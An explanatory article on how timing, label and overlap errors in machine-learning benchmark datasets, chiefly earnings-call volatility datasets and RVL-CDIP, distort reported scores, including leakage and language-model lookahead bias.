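# Timing, label and overlap errors in machine-learning benchmark datasets, and their effect on reported results

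## How a benchmark score is made and where errors enter

A machine-learning benchmark, which researchers use to compare models, consists of a fixed dataset, a fixed division of that dataset into training and test data, and a metric. Each example pairs an input with a label, the value a model should produce, and the metric computes a score by comparing the model's answers with the labels. Companies quote these scores when they release models, and regulators have started to rely on them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

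People assembling a dataset can make three kinds of errors that have nothing to do with the models. A timing error gives an event the wrong date or hour, or measures an outcome over the wrong days. A label error is a wrong answer in the answer key, such as a letter filed as a memo. An overlap error puts the same company, patient or page in both the training and the test data, so the model has trained on some of what it is tested on. One kind of error can cause another, and in the example that follows, a missing time of day produces a wrong label.

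### One earnings call, from record to table

The US retailer Target released its third-quarter results at 8:00 a.m. New York time on 15 November 2017, and its managers discussed them with analysts on a conference call. The call is one of 559 in EC, a 2019 dataset for predicting, from what managers say, how sharply a share price will move afterwards. In *Same Company, Same Signal*, Yu, Liu and He (2024) traced what happened to the Target call.

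The raw records are a transcript and a series of daily closing prices. Raw records can be faulty before anyone makes a decision about them. RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, comes from an archive that tobacco litigation made public. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) recalls that the collection's builders noted "missing or erroneous tags" in the archive. Duplicates can enter at this point too. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), a review, reports that only 32.9% of programming benchmarks removed duplicates from their collected data, and that more than half did not mention the step. Neither error is marked in the finished dataset, where a mistagged page has a category like any other page and a duplicate is another row.

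The event time, when the event happened, comes next. Target's results came out before the stock market opened, so investors traded on them that same day. EC had no field for whether results came before or after the trading day. Economists who study price reactions themselves take more care with announcement times. *Warp speed price moves* (2026), a study of price jumps after earnings announcements, used a second set of announcement times collected by hand from a news archive, because even slight inaccuracies would have spoiled the measured reaction.

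Event time differs from availability time, the earliest moment at which anyone could have used a piece of information. The discussion around the forum post *three subtle examples of data leakage* gives the example of a database that holds Enron's revenue for 2000, which someone later replaces with the corrected figure. The row's event time is still 2000 and its amount is correct, but nobody had that amount in 2000, so a model trained on the table learns from a fact its users could not have known then.

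Availability time sets the input cut-off, after which nothing may enter the model's input. A full transcript of an earnings call does not exist until the call ends. If the outcome period starts earlier, the label includes price moves from while managers were still talking. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does "Post-Call" Begin?*, therefore ask benchmark builders to state separately what the input contains, what evidence shows when it was complete, and when the outcome period starts. Otherwise, the timing assumption may be recorded only in the preprocessing code.

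The label rule turns records into labels. Here the label is volatility, the logarithm of the standard deviation of daily returns over a set number of trading days. Earlier researchers started the three-day window the day after the announcement, which gave 16, 17 and 20 November and a label of −3.703. Yu and colleagues started it on 15 November and got −2.726. If these are natural logarithms, the two labels correspond to typical daily swings of about 2.5% and 6.5%. The faulty window left out the day the market first reacted, but −3.703 is an ordinary value for three fairly calm days, so the label alone does not reveal the error. When people assign the labels, the rule is a set of written definitions. RVL-CDIP came without any, so for years researchers had nothing to check a doubtful page against.

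Each example also needs an entity identifier, which for a listed company is usually its ticker, the stock-exchange code (TGT for Target). Identifiers show which rows concern the same entity. If a company changes its ticker, as Meta did in 2022, from FB to META, a dataset may list it as two companies. Medical images need a patient number for the same reason. If the dataset builder drops it, one patient's scans look like those of several patients.

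The examples are then split into training and test sets. A random split assigns them by chance, a chronological split puts earlier examples in training and later ones in the test, and a grouped split keeps all the examples of one entity on the same side. The right choice depends on the claim being made. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count patients or units shared between training and test as an error unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. A model meant to forecast next quarter's volatility for companies it already knows can fairly be trained on their past calls, but its test score is weak evidence of how it would perform on new companies. A chronological split can still put the same company on both sides, a grouped split can still put later examples in training, and neither corrects a label that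 starts too early inside a single event.

For volatility the usual metric is mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and label. A model that forecast Target's true volatility exactly would have had a squared error of about 0.95 against the recorded label. The code that applies a metric can also fail. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined an airline customer-service test for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and one agent often closed its conversations another way. About half of its attempts went ungraded, and the system recorded each as a zero, the same score it gave a failure.

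The last step is the published table, in which one number may cover 40,000 test pages. On RVL-CDIP, one version of the LayoutLM model improved on the previous version by 0.19 percentage points of accuracy. Larson and Leach put the share of wrong labels in the corpus at about 10.5%, but the table does not include that figure.

### Why nobody notices

People often notice ordinary software bugs because the program stops. Liu found four errors in two carefully maintained public leaderboards. None of the errors raised an exception, gave a value outside the expected range or showed in the score itself. Finding each one required recalculating from lower-level records.

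Range checks can miss most unit errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a study of datasets that researchers compile from the scientific literature, tested several ways of finding errors planted in test corpora. A check on upper and lower bounds never raised a false alarm, but it caught only the 38% of unit errors that pushed a value out of the plausible range. Target's label would also have passed such a check.

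Comparing models does little to reveal label errors, because every model is scored against the same labels. When Ma and colleagues moved the outcome windows of before-market announcements one session later, the error of four fixed sets of predictions rose by roughly a fifth, but their ranking did not change. Reproducing another researcher's score from the same file checks the calculation but not the data in the file.

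Errors can also spread when researchers reuse files. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6% reuse data from existing benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues report that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark dataset was made. Yu and colleagues found the volatility errors in processed price files from the code repository of a model published in 2023, several years after the datasets themselves. Two of the papers on predicting civil wars that Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined had wrongly reused a dataset in which someone had already filled in the missing values. Releasing code does not solve the problem on its own because, as Liu observes, anyone who re-runs the code reproduces the same errors. Corrections tend to appear on a web page, where people who downloaded the data earlier never see them.

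Peer review rarely catches these errors. Reviewers often receive neither code nor data, and checking them takes longer than a review allows. Kapoor and Narayanan write on their project website, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, that nobody could have caught any of the civil-war errors by reading the papers. Testing on a second, independent dataset might have raised suspicion about RVL-CDIP, but 29 of the 34 document-classification papers that Larson and Leach surveyed reported tests only on data from the same tobacco archive.

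### Leakage, and how common it is

Leakage occurs when the training data or the input contains information that would not be available in the use the score is meant to represent. In an influential early definition, *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) describes it as information about the target that should not legitimately be available. Kapoor and Narayanan define it by its result, a spurious relationship between inputs and target caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data.

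Many construction errors are leakage, such as putting the same page in both the training and test sets, but others are not. Labeling a letter as a memo leaks nothing, and neither did Target's faulty label, which measured the wrong three days. The best-known survey of leakage, by Kapoor and Narayanan, sorts it into eight types but counts no other kind of error, so it leaves out many of the errors a dataset can contain.

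| Group | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separate | No test set | The researcher scores the model on its own training data |
| | Joint pre-processing | The researcher fills gaps or rebalances classes before splitting the data |
| | Joint feature selection | The researcher chooses input variables by looking at the whole dataset |
| | Duplicates | The same item sits in both training and test data |
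| Illegitimate features | (one type) | An input gives the answer away, as when the use of blood-pressure drugs helps "predict" hypertension |
| Test data unlike the population of the claim | Temporal leakage | Some test data predate the training data |
| | Non-independence | Samples from one patient sit on both sides |
| | Sampling bias | The test set leaves out hard cases, such as borderline cases of autism |

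A dataset's builder can cause duplicates, temporal leakage, non-independence and sampling bias before anyone trains a model. A builder who fills in missing values before releasing the data can also cause joint pre-processing. The remaining types mostly arise later, from choices made by whoever does the modelling.

In their 2023 article, Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. Their running list on the Princeton site had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by its last update in May 2024. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) still cites that figure.

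The total of 648 papers depends on what reviewers looked for. One review of legal research found faults in 156 of the 171 papers it covered, and those 156 make up nearly a quarter of the total. A neuroimaging review found a far lower share, 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan call their 2023 figure a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they suspect that the later figure is a vast underestimate, and that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers check their field's work more closely than researchers in other fields do. That seems right, but a count of affected papers doesn't measure how far each result moved, and many of the entries concern researchers who never set test data aside, which is not a fault of the dataset.

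### Errors that lower a score

Leakage usually raises a model's score, but some construction errors lower it. Roth ran deliberately faulty procedures on 2,047 datasets and measured the change in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Fitting a chain of preprocessing steps to the whole dataset, a textbook mistake, lowered AUC by 0.0069, because steps fitted separately to each portion of the data suited that portion slightly better. Ungraded conversations in Liu's airline test lowered the agent's score much more. Its accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 once Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule.

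Wrong labels can lower a model's score by counting correct answers as errors, and duplicates between the training and test data can raise it because the model can answer from memorized examples. A single dataset may contain both problems. RVL-CDIP has wrong labels, and about 35% of its test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. When Larson and Leach corrected all the defects they had found and retrained 13 models, every model scored higher, by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points.

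## Wrong release times in earnings-call volatility datasets

Hundreds of other calls have the same labeling mistake as Target's, because neither of the two datasets that researchers commonly used for this task before 2025 records the hour when results came out. One team has since counted the affected calls, and another has measured how such mistakes affect reported scores.

### The task and its label

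About 92% of US companies hold earnings calls, according to an investor-relations trade body. On these calls, which last about an hour, executives read a prepared statement and analysts ask questions. *What You Say and How You Say It Matters* (Qin and Yang, 2019) uses the words and recording of a call to predict how sharply the company's share price will swing over the following days. Qin and Yang predicted the size of the swings, or volatility, rather than their direction because economists largely agree that public information can predict volatility, while predicting price is much more controversial.

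Their dataset, EC, covers companies in the S&P 500 index in 2017. They downloaded 2,243 calls and kept the 576 for which they could match each transcript sentence to its audio. The copy that Yu and colleagues later analyzed has 559. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) used the same two websites and a similar matching method to build *MAEC*, a collection of 3,443 calls by 1,213 companies from February 2015 to June 2018. They divided each year's calls by date into training, validation and test sets. Later comparisons mostly use the 765 calls from 2015 and the 1,400 from 2016.

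Yu and colleagues published the third dataset, DEC, in 2025. It holds 1,800 calls, from 20 consecutive quarters between 2019 and 2023 for each of 90 large US companies. For each call, a field from a commercial data provider records whether the results came out before the market opened or after it closed. The team started with 110 companies and dropped those with incomplete records, including any without this field.

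The label is the same quantity in all three. The return on day i is the change in the closing price since the previous trading day, divided by the previous close. For a window of n trading days, with returns r₁ to rₙ and average return r̄, the label is

v = ln √[ ((r₁ − r̄)² + … + (rₙ − r̄)²) / n ]

The usual windows are 3, 7, 15 and 30 days. Because the target is the logarithm of volatility, the error depends on the ratio of forecast to true volatility. A forecast of 2% daily volatility when the truth is 3% is off by ln 1.5, or 0.41, which gives a squared error of 0.16. A forecast of 4% when the truth is 6% gives the same error.

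The three papers print this formula differently. Li and colleagues print it as above, counting from day 1. Qin and Yang also divide by the number of days, but their sum runs backwards from day t and has one term too many. Yu and colleagues sum forwards, also with one term too many, and omit the division, both in their first version from December 2024 and in the conference proceedings. The omission looks like a typesetting error, since their prompts to language models define the target as the logarithm of the standard deviation. Ma and colleagues, who used DEC's published labels, describe them as the logarithm of the population standard deviation, which divides by n. The figures below follow that convention.

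Leaving out the division would add half of ln n to every label, which is 0.55 for a three-day window. This constant would not change the difference between two three-day labels, and MSE would stay the same as long as predictions and labels followed the same convention. An otherwise unbiased model trained on one version and scored on the other would have an MSE about 0.30 higher.

Qin and Yang also give their windows in calendar days, which can't be literally right for the shortest window. The three calendar days after a Thursday call contain only one trading day, and the standard deviation of a single return is zero, which has no logarithm. They probably meant trading days, as Yu and colleagues assume, but a reader rebuilding the labels from the paper alone would have to guess.

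### Which trading day comes first

Target published its results on Wednesday, 15 November 2017. The return for that date runs from Tuesday's close to Wednesday's close, so it includes that day's market reaction to the results. If Target had published at 5:00 p.m., Wednesday's return would have been complete before the release, and the first reaction would have appeared in Thursday's return. The call would be dated 15 November in either case.

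When returns are calculated from closing prices, results released before the 4:00 p.m. close belong to that day's return, even if they come out during the session, and results released after it belong to the next trading day's. *Warp speed price moves* cites studies in which more than 95% of US companies announced outside trading hours, and one in which 99.1% of S&P 1500 companies did so between 2011 and 2015. A single field marking the release as before or after the close is therefore enough to place nearly every call.

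In EC's public release, Qin and Yang's *EarningsCall Dataset* (2019), each call has a folder named by company and date that contains a transcript and audio clips. The accompanying description mentions neither a release time nor volatility labels, so anyone who wanted labels had to obtain share prices and decide when the volatility window should start.

Starting the window on the day after the call is a natural reading of "following the call", and it is right for some calls. Qin and Yang's detailed example is the chipmaker AMD, whose shares fell 16.1% in after-hours trading after its call on 1 May 2017. A window that opens on 2 May includes that fall in its first return, but the same rule misses the first reaction to Target's call.

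A release time that is off by one session matters a great deal because prices react to results almost at once. *Warp speed price moves* examined 50 heavily traded shares over 12 years and found a price jump in more than 90% of after-hours sessions with earnings news, compared with 3.67% of after-hours sessions without it and 2.95% of regular trading sessions. A simulated trader who bought or sold according to the earnings surprise, at the actual quoted prices, made a statistically significant average profit only when trading within about five seconds.

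For Target, the lost day accounted for the largest part of the volatility that the label should have measured. The correct label, −2.726, is 0.977 higher than the recorded one, which means the correct volatility is about 2.7 times the recorded volatility. A perfect forecast scored against the recorded label would therefore have a squared error of about 0.95. The best average three-day error on EC among the models that Yu and colleagues compared is 0.553, so on this call the perfect forecast would look considerably worse than a typical forecast from a leading model.

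The faulty label can also make a wrong prediction score slightly better. Suppose a model predicted −3.226 for Target's reaction, half a unit too low. Its squared error would be 0.25 against the correct label and about 0.23 against the faulty one.

In EC and MAEC, the rule gives two different quantities the same name. The label includes the first reaction for companies that publish in the evening but leaves it out for those that publish in the morning, and neither dataset marks which labels include it. Predicting only the calm days after the first reaction would be a valid task if the label were defined that way for every company.

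The dating error also undermines the reason for using calls. Qin and Yang write that prices move most during the call, when executives start taking analysts' questions. If they dated their labels as the later price files do, the value their model had to predict for a morning call left out that movement.

A before-or-after field can still produce the wrong window if it is attached to the wrong date. For example, a company may publish its results one evening and hold its call the next morning. If the dataset pairs the date of the call with "after the close", the window will open one session too late, even though the field correctly describes the release. A dataset builder needs the date and time of both the release and the call. Even a correctly dated window opens at the previous close, before the managers have spoken. Ma and colleagues studied this separate problem with intraday prices.

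### How many calls are affected

Yu and colleagues looked up the release times and reported that results came out before the market opened for 368 calls in EC (69.3% of the dataset), 395 in the 2015 part of MAEC (64.3%) and 584 in the 2016 part (64.2%). These counts and percentages do not fit the dataset sizes given elsewhere in the paper.

| Dataset | Released before the opening | Share stated | Total implied by that share | Calls in the dataset | Share of all calls |
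|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC | 368 | 69.3% | 531 | 559 | 65.8% |
| MAEC 2015 | 395 | 64.3% | 614 | 765 | 51.6% |
| MAEC 2016 | 584 | 64.2% | 910 | 1,400 | 41.7% |

The conference version repeats the 2024 version's figures unchanged. One possible explanation is that the team could find release times for only some of the calls and computed the percentages from those. DEC, which like EC consists of large companies, provides some support for this, since 1,191 of the 1,710 DEC calls that Ma and colleagues examined (69.6%) were released before the market opened. If that explanation is right, the counts are too low, because some of the calls without a known release time must also have been released in the morning.

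The error affects 1,347 of the 2,724 calls in the three sets (49%), or about 66% of the calls if the smaller totals are right. The counts stop at 2016, and Yu and colleagues give no figure for MAEC's 1,278 calls from 2017 and 2018.

### The jump that disappears

Apart from the individual example, the strongest sign that the dates are wrong is a plot of returns. Yu and colleagues lined up the calls in each dataset by trading day and compared the size of price moves before and after the results. With the correct dates, price moves peak on the first day after the results in EC, both parts of MAEC, and DEC. With the original dates, that peak shrinks or disappears in EC and MAEC.

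A mixture of morning and evening releases should produce this pattern. The big move after an evening release falls on the day marked as the first after the results, while under the faulty rule the move after a morning release falls one day earlier, on the day marked as the last before the results. Averaging over both kinds of call spreads the peak over two neighboring days and makes each day look less unusual.

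Yu and colleagues found the same thing when they plotted volatility over three-day and seven-day windows. With correct dates, volatility was clearly higher in every window that included the first day after the results than in the others. The difference was smaller with the original dates, and in the seven-day plots it faded in the first and last windows that should have included that day.

The misplaced day can also affect a model's inputs, because many models for this task use recent volatility alongside the transcript. If the input series runs up to the day before the outcome window, then for a company like Target it ends with the market's reaction to the results, which the model was meant to forecast. If the series stops on the day before the call, the reaction appears in neither the input nor the label.

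Qin and Yang found that errors were much larger for short windows than for long ones, 1.371 at three days against 0.217 at 30 days for their best model. They attributed this to the strong price movements just after a call. The pattern remains when the dates are correct, although a lost day does matter most in a short window. On DEC in the first quarter of 2023, a simple average of each company's earlier labels had an error of 0.611 at three days and 0.074 at 30. A standard deviation computed from only three returns is noisy even when the returns come from the correct days.

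### Shifting the dates on purpose

The plots don't show how much the error changes a reported score. To measure this, Ma and colleagues (October 2026) introduced the error into DEC, a dataset with correct dates. They used 1,710 calls, all of DEC except the calls from one quarter. They moved the outcome windows of the 1,191 calls with morning releases one session later, as the faulty rule would have done, and rescored the saved predictions of four models. The 519 calls with evening releases kept their labels and served as a check on the procedure.

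| Window | Days the correct and shifted windows share | Rank correlation of correct and shifted labels | Rise in MSE across the four models | Same model stays best when companies / quarters are resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2 of 3 | 0.645 | 18.1–21.4% | 67% / 72% |
| 7 days | 6 of 7 | 0.822 | 8.1–10.1% | 95% / 83% |
| 15 days | 14 of 15 | 0.902 | 3.8–6.2% | 86% / 80% |

Ma and colleagues sorted the calls into five groups from calm to volatile and kept the group boundaries fixed when they shifted the windows. For three-day volatility, 43.5% of all calls changed group. Calls with evening releases could not change group because their windows did not shift, so this is about 62% of the calls with shifted windows. For 15-day volatility, 23.7% of all calls changed group.

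The effect fades with longer windows because the right and wrong windows have more days in common. Target's two three-day windows share 16 and 17 November and differ in one day at each end, while two 15-day windows that start a session apart share 14 days. The day of the results, which the wrong window misses, also has less weight in a longer average. If a share moves 5% on that day and 1.5%, up or down, on every other day, its volatility over three days, ignoring the average return, is 3.1% with the results day and 1.5% without it. Over 15 days, the figures are 1.9% and 1.5%. The difference between the logarithms of the two volatilities falls from 0.74 to 0.26. Its square, which is the error of a perfect forecast for the right window when scored against the wrong one, falls from 0.54 to 0.07.

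The average rise in error is far smaller than the 0.95 that Target's call would add to a perfect forecaster's error. The three-day errors that Yu and colleagues report on DEC for 2021 to 2023 are mostly between 0.35 and 0.75, so a rise of a fifth is roughly 0.1. The average rise is smaller partly because Target's reaction was large and partly because real models' own errors offset some of the effect of the wrong labels. When a reaction is stronger than a model predicted, the forecast is too low for the correct label and therefore closer to the faulty one, as with the forecast of −3.226 above.

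Ma and colleagues found the same order of the four models at every window length, whether they used MSE, mean absolute error or rank correlation. They then tested how stable that order was by repeatedly resampling whole companies or whole calendar quarters. At three days, the same model stayed best in about 67% of the company draws and 72% of the quarter draws, and at least one pair of models changed places in more than 40% of the draws. These figures do not improve steadily with longer windows, although the labels agree more closely. This suggests that the instability comes partly from how close the models' scores are, and that some of it would occur with any set of labels.

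The test provides little evidence about rankings in general, because it covers only four models, and they are an unusual selection. One is TSMixer, a time-series model. The other three are versions of a single network, and two of these have the names of baselines in which Yu and colleagues replaced the transcripts with random numbers. An unchanged order among these four doesn't establish that the order of 20 published models on EC would also stay the same.

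A bigger limitation is that Ma and colleagues did not retrain any model. They tested models trained on correct labels against faulty ones. After the shift, the morning calls' labels were lower on average than those in training, so the forecasts were systematically too high. The training labels in EC and MAEC have the same fault as the test labels, so a model trained on them would learn the lower general level, and that part of the error would disappear. The model could not fully adjust, since the files don't record which calls were in the morning. But if a company always publishes in the morning, a model that recognizes the company could learn to predict lower labels for it.

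The rise of 18 to 21% is therefore an estimate of the effect of scoring a properly trained model on wrongly dated labels. It does not show how much too high the published scores on EC or MAEC are, or whether they are too high at all. Ma and colleagues point out that retraining under each set of dates would also measure how far models adapt. Finding the error in the published scores would require correcting the dates in EC and MAEC, retraining the models and comparing the results.

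### Scores that still use the old labels

Yu and colleagues call the volatility values in earlier studies unreliable, yet they used those values for their own comparison on EC and MAEC. They write in the caption of their main results table that they did not adjust the release times there, to keep the comparison fair. They corrected the dates for DEC and for the plots of price moves.

The team had a practical reason for not correcting the labels. Its table combines its own scores with scores copied from earlier papers, including those for Qin and Yang's models and a 2023 model called KeFVP. An average error cannot be converted from one set of labels to another without the individual predictions behind it. If the team had corrected the labels only for its own models, their scores would not have been comparable with the copied ones.

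The paper's claim to the best result on the older benchmarks therefore depends on labels that its own appendix shows to be faulty. Averaged over the three datasets and four window lengths, the simple average of each company's past labels had an error of 0.257, compared with 0.258 for the best model that read transcripts and 0.274 for KeFVP. For this baseline, the team extended the price history back by five years, which added 2,195 earlier results for EC alone. If those earlier labels follow the same faulty rule as the test labels, and companies keep to their usual hour, much of the fault cancels out for the baseline, because it predicts calm labels from calm labels. A model that predicted the market's reaction from the content of the call would not have that advantage. The baseline leads the best transcript model by only 0.001, so correct dates could easily change which comes first, though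 it is hard to guess which of them the correction would favor.

The result on DEC is more reliable because DEC's labels have the correct dates. Over 2021 to 2023, the same baseline had an average error of 0.252 on this dataset, compared with 0.260 for the best model that used transcripts. The paper's main argument, that models mostly pick up which company is speaking, therefore does not depend on the EC and MAEC figures.

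Anyone who tests a new model on the older datasets must choose, as Yu and colleagues did, between correcting the labels and being able to compare the new score with everything published since 2019. Researchers were still testing models on MAEC in 2026, and whether a score uses correct dates depends on how the team prepared its price data. Readers can't tell this from a paper that gives only "MAEC, three-day MSE". If the earlier teams had published their predictions for each call, anyone could now rescore them on corrected labels, as Ma and colleagues did for DEC.

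## Outcome windows that open before the input is complete

Even with the correct dates, a volatility window opens at the last closing price before the results, so the label includes price moves from before and during the call, even though the model's input is the full transcript of that call. Suppose a company publishes strong results at 7:00 a.m., its shares rise 6% before the market opens, and on the 8:30 call managers sound cheerful and analysts congratulate them. A return measured from the previous close will include that 6% rise. A model that detects the cheerful tone will seem to have predicted the rise, although nobody who waited for the transcript could have profited from it.

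According to Ma and colleagues, some published benchmarks pair complete calls with returns measured from the start of the call or earlier. A chronological split doesn't prevent this error, because the overlap is between the input and the outcome window of the same call.

### Three starting prices for one return

In an experiment separate from their rescoring of DEC, Ma and colleagues used intraday prices for 552 calls that 24 large US companies held between 2018 and 2024. For each call they calculated three returns. All three end at the closing price one trading day after the date of the call, and they differ only in the starting price:

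- The previous close is the closing price on the last trading day before the date of the call.
- The call-start price is the price at the end of the first five-minute trading interval that begins after the call's listed start.
- The call-end price follows the same rule but counts from the call's estimated end plus 15 minutes, an allowance for processing.

The labels are logarithmic returns, 100 × ln(final price / starting price), because these add up exactly over consecutive periods. The return from the previous close equals the return between that close and the call-start price, plus the return from the call-start price. The difference between the two labels is therefore exactly the price move that the later start leaves out.

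Microsoft's call on 27 July 2021 was listed to start at 5:00 p.m. and ended at an estimated 6:00:20 p.m. The market had closed, so both later starting prices are the 9:35 price from the next morning. The return to the close on 28 July was −0.98% from the previous close and −0.42% from 9:35. The previous close here is that of 26 July, since Microsoft's closing prices of $289.05 on that day and $286.22 on 28 July reproduce the −0.98%. The longest window therefore includes a full day of trading, on 27 July, before Microsoft had published anything.

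| Change of starting price | Average change in the return | Returns that change sign | Calls that move to another fifth of the distribution | Rank correlation of the two returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous close to call start | 3.43 points | 32.1% | 65.2% | 0.506 |
| Call start to call end | 0.62 points | 9.4% | 28.3% | 0.900 |
| Previous close to call end | 3.52 points | 34.1% | 67.9% | 0.465 |

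Most of the disagreement comes from the hours before the call, when the market was reacting to the published results or trading as usual. Price moves during the call matter less, but a model that predicts only whether a share will rise or fall would still be marked differently on almost one call in ten if the window opened after the call instead of at its start. Half of the returns changed by less than 0.18 points between those two start times, so many of the sign changes probably involve returns close to zero. A benchmark that scores only direction gives these changes the same weight as larger ones.

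These averages include 241 calls that the choice can't affect because, as with Microsoft's, the call-start and call-end prices are the same. These are all 206 calls held after the market closed and 35 others. Among the remaining 311, the return changed sign for 16.7% and half moved to another fifth. The problem is therefore concentrated in calls that run into trading hours or end just before the market opens.

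The 15-minute allowance is an assumption, so Ma and colleagues tried allowances from zero to two hours. The share of sign changes ranged from 6.5% to 15.0%, and the share of calls that moved to another fifth ranged from 21.0% to 35.9%. Having only 24 companies adds further uncertainty. When they resampled the companies, the 95% interval for the share of sign changes at the 15-minute allowance was 5.6% to 13.6%.

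### What happens to a tone score

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the starting price changes a conclusion about language. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open language model from Alibaba, to label each of 8,610 question-and-answer exchanges as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The model received one exchange at a time, without prices or results. A call's tone score is the number of positive answers minus the number of negative ones, divided by the number of exchanges. Since only 2.5% of answers were negative, the score mostly separates positive calls from neutral ones.

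They regressed each of the three returns on this score, controlling for the company, the quarter, the time of day, and the number and length of the answers. They did the same with two simpler measures of tone, one from FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, and one from counts of positive and negative words. The table gives the difference in return, in percentage points, associated with a tone score one standard deviation higher.

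| Starting price | Qwen3-4B | FinBERT | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous close | +1.12 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Call start | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Call end | −0.23 | −0.08 | −0.07 |

A researcher who measured returns from the previous close would conclude that Qwen's tone score is substantially related to them. Starting the return with the call accounted for 1.26 points of the total 1.36-point fall. The most likely explanation is that good results raised the share price before the call and also made the answers more positive, so the score mainly reflected news that investors already had.

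Delaying the start also shortens the window, which could by itself weaken a relationship. Ma and colleagues therefore tested a window that started at the call-end price and lasted exactly 390 trading minutes, one ordinary trading day. The coefficient was almost the same, −0.23. None of the scores they tested had a significant relationship with these returns after correction for multiple tests, so the small negative values are not evidence that cheerful calls precede falling prices.

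They call this analysis exploratory because they had looked at the Qwen score and the others before fixing the set of tests. Only one of the three scores in the table dropped sharply, but all three lost their positive relationship with returns once the return window opened at the start of the call. For a claim that tone predicts returns, leaving out the hours before the call matters far more than whether the window opens at the call's start or its end, though that choice matters more for the labels of individual calls.

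The sample is selective. Ma and colleagues began with 2,094 calls by 30 companies from 2006 to 2024, but only 755 (36.1%) had a usable start time, and only 552 (26.4%) also had a recording and complete prices. These 552 calls came from later years and larger companies than the original set, and only two date from 2018. The results may not hold for small companies, whose shares trade less.

The times are also approximate. Most start times come from the headers of archived web pages, and the researchers corrected six by hand. They estimated the end of each call by adding the length of the recording to the listed start, so a call that began late also ended later than their estimate. Nobody recorded when each transcript became available. They say a study may claim to predict what happens after the input only if its authors observed when the input was complete or have a safe upper limit for that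 time. Their own call-end returns don't meet this standard.

### When the window should span the event

A window that opens at the previous close is the right choice for measuring how the market received the news, because a later start would miss the first reaction, which is much of what the researcher wants to measure. *Warp speed price moves* and most event studies in finance examine price reactions of this sort.

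Such a window can also provide training labels for a later forecast. *PEAD.txt*, a study of how share prices drift in the months after results, trained a text model on past earnings calls and their one-day abnormal returns (the actual return minus the expected return). The model learned which phrases the market had treated as good or bad news. The study then scored new calls and tracked the prices that followed. Its main finding was that, between 2010 and 2019, the drift associated with the text score was larger at every quarter mark within a year than the familiar drift after a surprise in the earnings figure.

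A forecast based on a complete earnings call needs an outcome window that opens after the call ends. Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, used 412,248 calls and assumed that each lasts about an hour. If a call starts by 3:00 p.m. New York time, a position opens at that day's closing price. If it starts later, the position opens at the next day's closing price. The label is the share's return over the following trading day minus the market's return. The price move before the position opens is an input to the forecast, so describing that move does not count toward the model's results.

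In this design, forecasts from company size and past returns had an average rank correlation of 0.025 with the next day's returns, and adding the text raised the correlation by 0.012. The increase is statistically significant, but it is so small that even a modest share of the earlier reaction leaking into the label could have a larger effect.

Either kind of study is a problem only when it is reported as the other. A model can be good at recognizing how the market reacted to a call but unable to forecast what happens next, and a return measured from the previous close can't distinguish the two abilities.

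### The model's own training cut-off

Even when the outcome window opens long after the call, a large language model may already contain information about the outcome. Developers train these models on text collected up to a cut-off date. A model with a cut-off in December 2023 may have been trained on articles about what happened to a company's shares after its call in 2020. Giving the model only the 2020 transcript doesn't remove anything it learned from those articles. The model's own availability time is therefore later than the outcome. The calls in EC and MAEC date from 2018 or earlier, so this problem affects any current language model tested on them.

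*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that apply language models to finance, and only 26.8% of them acknowledged the use of future information as a problem. It also notes that future information can enter through documents a system looks up during the test. Web pages often change after publication but keep their original date, so filtering by date can let later information through.

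Kodak is an extreme example of what a model can recall. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If a test shows this model the loan headline and asks for a forecast, the answer could therefore come from memory instead of the headline.

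Gao and colleagues repeated the question for 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, allowing the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". They measured recall as the combined probability of "up" and "down". Separately, the model rated each headline as good, neutral or bad for the share price. A rating one step better went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall measure was zero, and 0.30 points higher when it was one. The recall answers also predicted returns on their own, without any headline.

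The effect was weaker for earnings calls. Across 106,994 calls, a one-standard-deviation rise in the recall measure strengthened the model's forecasts of capital spending by about 12%, compared with 32% for the headlines. The combined probability of "up" and "down" exceeded one half for only 2.1% of these calls.

Part of the headline result may have another cause. A model probably recalls best the days that received the most news coverage, and prices move more on those days, so even a rating based only on the headline would predict a larger return. Data from 2024, after the model's cut-off, can't separate the two explanations, because the recall measure was practically zero for every headline. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, and by more per step than before the cut-off (0.44 percentage points against 0.21), so recall can't account for all of the model's apparent skill.

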